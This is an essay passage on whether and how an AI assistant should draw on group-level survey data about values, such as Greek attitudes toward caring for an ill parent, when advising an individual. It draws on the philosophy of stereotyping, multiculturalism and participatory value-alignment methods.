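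More information about a person doesn't necessarily stop a model from stereotyping them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared models given a person's full data with models given only the demographics. With full data, the models' answers were only slightly more accurate, and they were closer to the demographics-only answers than to the person's own. A developer who gives the assistant both a group label and the daughter's own words should therefore change each separately and compare the effects on the advice. If changing the label affects the advice more than changing her words does, the label has too much influence.

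### What it costs to find out

Asking people about their values takes time. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) built its profiles from a 57-item questionnaire that scored 959 Americans on 19 values. Few people who want advice about a care home would complete a questionnaire that long first.

The assistant needs only a few answers if it picks the questions well, and here a group description is useful even if the assistant never guesses from it. Information theory measures the uncertainty about a yes/no answer in bits. If a share p of the group says yes, it is:

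−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

About 60% of the Greek sample accepted the duty to care for an ill parent, so asking a Greek user resolves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, nearly the maximum of 1. In China, where 98% accepted it, the same question resolves 0.14 bits. The assistant should ask the Greek user and can usually skip the question for the Chinese user, unless a wrong guess would seriously harm her. The CARESSES software instead asks first about whatever is most probable. That suits a robot choosing pleasant topics of conversation, but it is an inefficient way to learn where someone disagrees with her group.

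Her answers also make her easier to identify. In the American survey that Wang and colleagues used, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of respondents and eight survey answers singled out 18%. The details and answers together singled out 90%. Removing a user's name therefore does little to protect her privacy if the system stores her values with her age and religion. Wang and colleagues recommend passing a demographic detail to a model only if the purpose requires it. If a user seeking advice has already explained what she thinks, the small gain in accuracy is a weak reason to include her religion.

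### Guessing the group from a cue

Systems sometimes guess which group a person belongs to so that they don't have to ask. In another CARESSES script, the robot sees that Mrs Chakrabarti is wearing a sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her with the Namaste gesture. The guess is right, but moments later the robot calls her by her first name, which many older Indians find rude, and has to apologise. The robot offended her despite knowing her group, and would have avoided this by asking how she would like to be addressed.

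Text also gives cues about the user. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested how well Llama-3.3-70B could guess users' details from chat logs stripped of personal information. The model scored 0.86 out of 1 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a user's history was enough for it to settle on a country and a gender.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. It classified half the women as men, and about half the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians as American or British. It failed to identify anyone over 45 correctly, so it would probably have misjudged the age of a fifty-year-old daughter. A system that works this way can stereotype a user twice, first when it infers her group from her writing and again when it infers her values from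 the group.

The choice of cue also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that conclusions about how models adapt to users depend on which cue researchers test. Wedgwood and colleagues ask whether speaking a language should count as evidence of someone's identity and values. A message in Greek is decent evidence that the writer wants an answer in Greek, but much weaker evidence of what she thinks she owes her father.

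Users rarely find out about such guesses. *DAIQ* (2025), which tested whether models infer a user's demographics from a question alone, warns that other software may store these inferences and build profiles that people can't inspect or correct. The daughter can't object to a hidden field that affects every later reply the way she could object to a reply that said "as a Greek woman, you may feel..."

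If a system guesses a person's group, it should rely more on what the person says because the guess is uncertain. Suppose a surname gives a 50% chance that the user is Greek and a 50% chance that she is Dutch. If the average sense of duty is 6 among Greeks and 4 among the Dutch, with a variance of 1 within each group, the starting estimate is 5. The variance around that estimate is 2, of which 1 comes from differences within the groups and 0.5 × 0.5 × (6 − 4)² = 1 comes from not knowing which group is hers. With σ² = 1, her first answer should get a weight of 0.67, compared with 0.5 if the system knew her nationality. A system that treats its guess about her nationality as a fact gives her answer too little weight. If it can ask only one question, it will usually learn more by asking about her father than by asking whether she is Greek.

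## From what a group values to how a system should treat its members

Suppose the assistant weighs its evidence perfectly. The Greek daughter hasn't yet said anything about her own views, so it estimates a roughly 60% chance that she accepts a duty to care for her father, and it opens by recommending care at home. She could still object to this treatment on moral grounds, and a better estimate wouldn't resolve that objection.

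### A probable belief that still seems wrong

Philosophers often discuss this kind of complaint using the case of the Black historian John Hope Franklin. He was hosting a dinner at his Washington club when a woman mistook him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Weak evidence can't fully explain what she did wrong because, as Renée Bolinger points out in *The rational impermissibility of accepting racial generalizations*, we can make it as probable as we like that Franklin is on the staff by imagining more Black attendants at the club.

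Philosophie.ch (2022) lists four diagnoses of such cases:

- **The action view:** the woman may believe that Franklin is staff, but she shouldn't act on it.
- **Pragmatism:** the evidence supports her belief, but morally she shouldn't hold it.
- **Statistical deficiency:** statistics alone never justify a flat belief about one person.
- **Moral encroachment:** the moral stakes make her belief irrational, because they raise the amount of evidence she needs.

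All four views count against an assistant announcing, "You'll want to keep your father at home," but not against it saying, "Many Greek families try care at home first. Is that what you want?" The second version draws on the same survey but makes no claim about the daughter. The views differ on what the system may infer without saying it. On the action view, storing a hidden field that reads "accepts duty to parents: yes" is not wrong until something uses it. On the other three, the field itself is objectionable if a stored field counts as a belief.

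### When a generalisation becomes a stereotype

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, uses "stereotype" only for a false or misleading generalisation that a person holds so rigidly that counterevidence rarely changes it. Someone who grows up believing that Midwesterners are unfriendly and then drops the idea after meeting some has made a mistake but hasn't stereotyped anyone. By this standard, "Greeks look after their parents" is probably a stereotype because it implies that nearly all of them do, whereas "about 60% of a Greek sample accepted the duty" is not. Blum also rejects the idea that a group difference gives a stereotype a "kernel of truth". Greeks could accept the duty far more often than the Dutch without the generalisation about Greeks being even roughly true.

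Other people use the word "stereotype" more broadly, and this has had legal consequences. Beeghly describes a 2001 US Supreme Court case about how mothers and fathers pass on citizenship. Justice Kennedy argued that a true and justified generalisation about mothers could not be a stereotype, and four dissenting justices strongly objected. Cardiff University's *The Multiple Ways to Criticise Stereotyping* points out that a person can misjudge someone by applying an accurate generalisation to her, which is a good argument for the dissenters' side.

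Blum also objects to some uses of true generalisations. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in American schools. He thinks a teacher shouldn't treat a Latino student as someone who will probably drop out, but may watch for signs of trouble and step in sooner. The Greek assistant could use its survey in the same way. The 60% figure gives it good reason to ask early on whether her family expects her to provide care at home, though not to recommend that she do so.

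A system can also describe a group accurately but bring up a person's membership in it too often. In one of Blum's examples, Mary has an accurate and varied picture of Japanese people, but she constantly mentions that her acquaintance Noriko is Japanese. Noriko is also a lawyer, a daughter and a would-be politician, and she feels that Mary doesn't see her as an individual. Even an assistant with good data would have the same effect if it put "as a Greek woman" into every reply.

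A language model can be rigid in its stereotyping even though it usually accepts a correction at once. One form of rigidity Blum describes is acknowledging counterevidence in the moment but keeping the same stereotype afterwards. An assistant does this if it apologises to one Greek daughter and then makes the same flat assumption about the next. The remedy is to correct the description of the group, for instance by adding the share of people in it who disagree.

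### Treating her as an individual

The daughter would naturally complain that the assistant didn't treat her as an individual. Blum thinks this failure is part of what makes all stereotyping bad. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that no version of the complaint applies to every case of wrongful stereotyping.

Beeghly defines stereotyping neutrally, as judging people by the groups they belong to or appear to belong to. In a case she calls Help, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket expects someone in a uniform to help her. The child judges a stranger entirely by group and does nothing wrong, so judging people by group can't be wrong in itself.

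The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a less demanding rule, that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us. This rule can account for the Help case, but Beeghly objects with another case, Bigot. A man on a bus passes gay protesters and silently judges them to be degenerates. He grew up in a sect that kept other information from him, and he can't get off the bus to learn more. He has used all the information available to him and has still wronged the protesters. The rule also applies equally well to a cup in a cupboard, so it can't explain why people in particular deserve such care.

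Benjamin Eidelson's account does explain this. In his view, people are individuals in a morally important sense because they have autonomy, the ability to make their own choices and so partly shape their own lives. Eidelson (2020) concludes that respecting a person requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of her own choices, where relevant and available, and leaving room for her to choose differently in future. Respect doesn't require giving up generalisations, a point Eidelson (2013) also stresses in *Treating People as Individuals*.

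Under this account, the assistant does not wrong the daughter by starting from the survey while it knows nothing else about her. Suppose she then writes that she nursed her mother for six years and swore never to do it again. If the assistant still suggests care at home first because she is Greek, it lets the survey result override the best evidence of who she is. The assistant would make a different mistake if it wrote "Greek daughters can't bring themselves to use a care home", because it would be treating her decision as already made for her.

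Eidelson uses the argument against simply banning group information. Writing about race in American law, he argues that we often can't understand someone's choices without knowing how others have treated her and what options she had. If the daughter's aunts regard a care home as abandonment, choosing one may take courage. An assistant that didn't know this could mistake a painful decision for a routine one.

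Omitting a person's group may also lead a reader or a model to assume another one. *The Indignities of Color Blindness* presents a hypothetical in which university admissions officers read about an accomplished pianist from rural Texas. If the file doesn't mention race, they may assume that the applicant is white. Similarly, a language model given no country behaves roughly as if the prompt had named the United States. So a developer who deletes "Greek" from the prompt to avoid stereotyping may be imposing American assumptions about ageing parents. I think this is the best argument for using group information at all, though it supports asking the daughter at least as strongly as it supports describing Greeks to the model.

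Beeghly uses the Bigot example again to reply to Eidelson. The man on the bus thinks the protesters have freely chosen to act badly, so he doesn't deny their ability to choose, and he has no evidence about their lives to ignore. This limits Eidelson's account without refuting it, because Eidelson never claimed that every wrongful act of discrimination fails to treat people as individuals.

The limit matters for the care home. An assistant might recommend care at home to daughters and paid help to sons because most families in its data do this. Even if it took full account of what each user said and dropped the recommendation whenever someone objected, it would still push unpaid work towards women, and the main wrong would be inequality.

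In her 2025 book, Beeghly argues for "radical pluralism", the view that prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality and lost freedom can each make stereotyping wrong, though none of them is present in every case. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, admires the book but objects that this view gives people no way to settle a dispute. If Greek women call a recommendation disrespectful and its developer replies that the benefits outweigh the disrespect, they can't use a list of possible wrongs to determine who is right. The list is still useful to a developer who has only checked whether her figures are accurate.

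Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, add that the opposite mistake is also possible. They distinguish groups that can act, because their members share intentions or have formal ways of deciding, from social categories such as "women", which can't decide anything. Someone who acts as part of the first kind of group deserves recognition in that role. If the daughter and her brothers have agreed on a plan and she is writing for all of them, an assistant that keeps asking what she personally wants has misunderstood her. But "Greek Orthodox women" can't make a decision about her father the way her family can, so the assistant should never present their most common answer as a group decision.

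### What statistics allow anyone to believe

The philosopher Sarah Moss argued in *Moral Encroachment* (2018) that moral considerations can affect what we are justified in believing. In related work she proposes a rule that morality often requires us, when we form beliefs about a person, to keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. Knowing something requires ruling out the alternatives we have to consider, and a survey can't rule out that someone is an exception. The rule casts doubt on even hedged beliefs, such as "she probably accepts the duty". The assistant can know that 60% of a Greek sample accepted the duty, but it needs information from the daughter herself to draw a conclusion about her.

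Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the evidence supports it and nobody acts on it. One of her examples is a waiter who relies on statistics about tipping to conclude that a Black diner will tip badly. If Basu is right, the daughter has a complaint against a profile she never sees.

One reply to Moss is that we should base our beliefs on evidence and use morality to decide how to act. In the Chinese survey, 98% of respondents accepted the duty to care for an ill parent. An adviser who refused to expect this of a Chinese user would be ignoring strong evidence and might give worse advice. Moss can answer that her rule applies in many situations but not all, though a developer would then need to know which ones.

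High moral stakes can also make a belief easier to justify, and *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers racial generalisations for which they do. Similarly, in the care home case, if the assistant has data showing that carers in the daughter's position often hide their exhaustion, it should be quick to suspect that she needs help. An unneeded offer would take a few seconds of her time, but her health could suffer if she needed help and the assistant didn't offer it. The amount of evidence the assistant needs therefore depends on what would happen if it were wrong about her.

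Philosophers disagree about whether morality affects justification at all, and Moss's own 2024 paper on the subject is titled *How to Do Without Encroachment*. The dispute makes little difference to the assistant, because on either view it is acceptable to report the survey as a fact about Greeks and then ask the daughter about herself.

### From "most members value X" to "act on X"

A system can use a statistic about a group's values as evidence about one of its members. A developer might instead treat the statistic as a reason in itself, and argue that an assistant in Greece should promote what most Greeks value because most Greeks value it.

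Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies differ in their moral beliefs, and the surveys leave little doubt that they do. Normative relativism, in the version that matters here, is the claim that people ought to follow the values of their own society and that outsiders ought not to interfere. Some anthropologists have argued from the first claim to the second. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association's executive board argued that differences between cultures should be respected because science had found no way to rank them.

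The conclusion doesn't follow, as we can see by writing out the argument for the care home:

1. Most Greeks accept that children must care for an ill parent.
2. An adviser ought to recommend what most members of the user's group value.
3. So the assistant ought to recommend that the daughter care for her father.

A survey can establish the first line but has no bearing on the second, which is a moral principle and needs a moral defence. The principle also applies to everyone, which makes it an odd one for a relativist to rely on. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in 1972. This kind of relativist says that "right" only means "right for a given society", then concludes that it is wrong to interfere with other societies, using "wrong" in a sense that isn't relative to any society.

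The principle also leads to strange advice. Pew found far less support in Kerala than in Karnataka for making sons responsible for ageing parents, so a son who moved from Karnataka to Kerala would get the opposite recommendation, although nothing else about him or his father had changed. If he belongs to several groups whose majorities disagree, the principle provides no way to choose between them. And if most members of his group want advisers to think for themselves, an adviser who follows the majority on that point has to stop deferring to it on others.

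Group values can still give an assistant reasons to act when combined with more modest premises. If the daughter wants to stay on good terms with her aunts, the fact that many Greeks accept the duty is a reason to warn her how the aunts may react and to help her prepare for the conversation. But this reason comes from what she wants, and it disappears if she doesn't care what they think.

### Should a chatbot follow local values by default?

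*Values in Conflict*, published on 21 January 2026 by the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation, proposes that chatbots by default follow "the predominant values of a user's place and culture". It aims for advice to fit the user's "baseline cultural expectations", and it describes the intended user as "the typical person".

There is a reasonable case for local defaults. Every chatbot has some default, and it currently leans Western. A foreign default can do damage, for example by encouraging a user to be blunt with a relative who will take it as contempt. A local default works well for differences like IFIT's own example, where one culture may prize formality and another warmth. If the assistant addresses an older Greek woman formally and she prefers first names, she can say so, and nobody is worse off.

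The duty to look after a parent is a much harder case because the default could affect years of someone's life. "Predominant" is also a strong word for a value that 40% of the Greek sample did not endorse.

IFIT also sketches a rubric for how well a system handles conflicts between values, and a system that applied a default without saying so would score badly. The rubric has five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. A model scores 0 for self-reflection if it doesn't acknowledge that values shape its answers, and 3 if it can explain how its response would change under other defaults. It scores 0 for symmetry if it dismisses one side as irrational, backward or immoral. To score well, the Greek assistant would have to tell the daughter which values its recommendation assumes and also make a good case for the care home, which would leave the default with little effect on the answer. IFIT calls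 the rubric incomplete and an "early provocation", so IFIT may still resolve this tension.

### Dissenters and minorities inside the group

A local default protects Greeks from American values but does nothing for a Greek who disagrees with other Greeks. Political philosophers call such people internal minorities, or minorities within minorities. They need not even be a minority. Suppose that 80% of the men in a community and 40% of the women accept that children must care for their parents at home. If there are as many women as men, the overall figure is 60%, and an assistant that follows it will promote a duty that most women reject, though they may well do most of the caring. (These numbers are invented, but the overall figure matches the Greek one.)

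In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin argued that cultural rules often burden women most because many of them concern marriage, children and housework. She added that the people who speak for a culture are often its older men. Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over a group's rights. Her critics replied that she had stereotyped minority cultures by portraying them as more uniformly patriarchal than they are.

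Uma Narayan's version is harder to dismiss on those grounds. She grew up in India and objects both to Western writers who treat Indian culture as fixed and to Indian traditionalists who call feminists "Westernised". She argues that both imagine a culture as a sealed package of values. In practice, powerful members choose which changes count as betrayal. They may accept new machines and clothes without complaint, then appeal to tradition when women want something different. A model trained on such people's statements would learn to classify care homes, but not mobile phones, as un-Greek.

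Anne Phillips, in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), wants to keep policies that protect minorities but drop the assumption that culture determines what their members do. She notices a double standard when people explain a minority member's behaviour by her culture but a majority member's by her reasons. An assistant applies this double standard if it asks a Dutch daughter what she wants but tells a Greek daughter what her community expects.

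The best-known defence of group-based claims is Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), which argues that people need a culture to be free, because it supplies the options they choose from and makes those options meaningful. A larger society can take those options away through ordinary majority decisions. Kymlicka therefore supports "external protections", which shield a group from the larger society, but opposes "internal restrictions", which a group uses to control its own members.

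This distinction would make a sensible rule for the Greek assistant. Under it, the assistant may use group information to keep care at home among the options, with practical help for families who want it, even if most of the model's training text favours care homes. It may not use that information to steer a daughter back towards care at home once she wants something else. Okin replied to Kymlicka that the worst restrictions on women are often informal and happen at home, where a test of legal rights and liberties misses them. An assistant giving family advice works in that setting, so it can reinforce a restriction just by repeating what everyone expects.

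Members of a group sometimes want a simplified description of it. In the 1980s, Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak called this "strategic essentialism". A group may present itself as united for a political purpose, provided that the strategy is visible and its members know the unity is partly a fiction. An association of Greek carers, for example, might campaign for home care funding under the slogan "Greek families look after their own". This becomes a problem when a developer copies the slogan into a system prompt, because the model receives the simplified description without the political purpose behind it. Spivak later complained that people had misused her phrase in a similar way, as an excuse for plain essentialism.

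### Who may describe a group?

For the campaign, somebody also had to decide that the association had the authority to speak for Greek families. A parish council or a carers' association can appoint a spokesperson, but a social category such as "Greek daughters" can't, so nobody has a mandate to speak for it. The most anyone can do is report what some Greek daughters have said and name who they were.

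Linda Alcoff's essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) argues that who is speaking affects what a statement means and how people receive it, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones often reinforce the inequality between them, even when they mean well. This applies to describing people too, because anyone who describes others' needs is partly speaking in their place. But Alcoff also rejects speaking only for oneself as the solution, because a person who does that may be avoiding responsibility, and because sometimes those who need a spokesperson have no safe way to speak.

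She asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their own position shapes what they say, to whom they are accountable, and what effects their words will have. A developer in California who writes a paragraph on Greek family values would struggle most with accountability, because the daughter can't see the paragraph, doesn't know who wrote it and can't get it changed. Generating the paragraph with a language model makes this worse, since a model's portrayal of a group can resemble what outsiders say more than what members say.

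The author would be in a better position if they were Greek, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because a Greek bishop, a Greek care-home owner and an exhausted Greek daughter would each write a different paragraph.

### Asking communities directly

Some researchers have tried to give group members more control than a survey does. For STELA (2024), Stevie Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions with people from historically disadvantaged communities in the United States about how a language model should behave. They derived rules from these discussions and compared them with rules written by developers. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that the two sets of rules differed, partly because of the communities' histories of oppression.

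The main advantage of a discussion over a survey average is that participants can change the question. Greeks taking the World Values Survey answer whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent. In a discussion, Greek carers might say they are more bothered by something else, such as an assistant that assumes the daughter will do the work. They can also give their reasons and hear each other's.

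However, a few discussion groups can't show how common a view is. A daughter who could tick "disagree" on a form may also keep quiet in front of women who remind her of her aunts. Li adds that such methods place the work on the communities, and that the results may depend on whether a community has organisations to support that work. The groups that models serve worst could then be the least able to correct the models.

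Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to averaging or voting on values because values depend on context and because people learn. They argue that an average would favour "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They instead propose a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation.

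A chatbot first interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what the participant would pay attention to when answering her and writes the result on a "values card". This moves people away from slogans: in one case, what might have been recorded as "follow the word of the religious leader" became a question about whether the girl could find people in her life with more experience. Participants then read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.

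To rank the values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages, which follows chains of arrows. Suppose a Greek graph has three values:

- A: keep the father at home whatever it costs
- B: find out what the father wants
- C: find out what he wants and what the carer can sustain

A hundred people judge the step from A to B and ten judge the step from B to C, and nearly all agree that each step is an improvement. B has by far the most direct votes, but PageRank with its usual settings scores A at 18%, B at 34% and C at 47%, because support for B over A also counts toward C.

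Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and politics. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. One value, "Informed Autonomy", came from women who had considered having an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. This is a single example, but it suggests that the method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand.

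Some of the agreement in these results may reflect good storytelling, because GPT-4 wrote the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model. Participants also chose values from other scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that many are too broad to disagree with.

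Unlike a survey average, the graph records the situation in which a value applies and which values participants judge to be improvements on others. It leaves out the share of people who hold each value, so it wouldn't help predict what the daughter's aunts will say. It also doesn't close the gap between "is" and "ought". The fact that most participants consider C wiser than A is still a fact about the participants, though it is a better starting point for a moral argument than a count of who holds A. An arrow needs a majority, so a small group with a different idea of wisdom can still lose every vote.

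### When each position permits a group description

The positions would allow the Greek assistant to do different things with its 60% figure.

| Position | Permits a group description if | Example for the Greek assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blum | It is true and gives way to evidence | Ask early whether her family expects her to provide care |
| Eidelson | It doesn't crowd out her own choices | Start from the survey, then follow what she says |
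| Beeghly | It also avoids prejudice, harm and inequality | Check that sons and daughters get the same advice |
| Moss and Basu | Nobody treats it as settling what she believes | Give the figure as a fact about Greeks only |
| IFIT | The values predominate in her place and culture | Suggest care at home by default |
| Okin, Narayan and Phillips | It includes dissent and doesn't bind members | Say how many disagree, and whether women differ from men |
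| Kymlicka | It protects members' options without restricting them | Keep both care at home and the care home on the list |
| Spivak | Members use it openly for a purpose of their own | Attribute the slogan to the campaign |
| Alcoff | Its authors answer to the people it describes | Show her who wrote it and how to object |

In a conversation, the assistant can meet nearly all of these conditions by using the figure to choose its questions and basing its advice on her answers. Someone writing a printed leaflet for Greek families can't ask readers questions, but could still describe care at home, paid help and care homes, say that Greeks disagree about what children owe their parents, and make no claim about what a good Greek daughter does. Under IFIT's default, the leaflet would present care at home first, and the writer would need a reason besides the 60% for that order.
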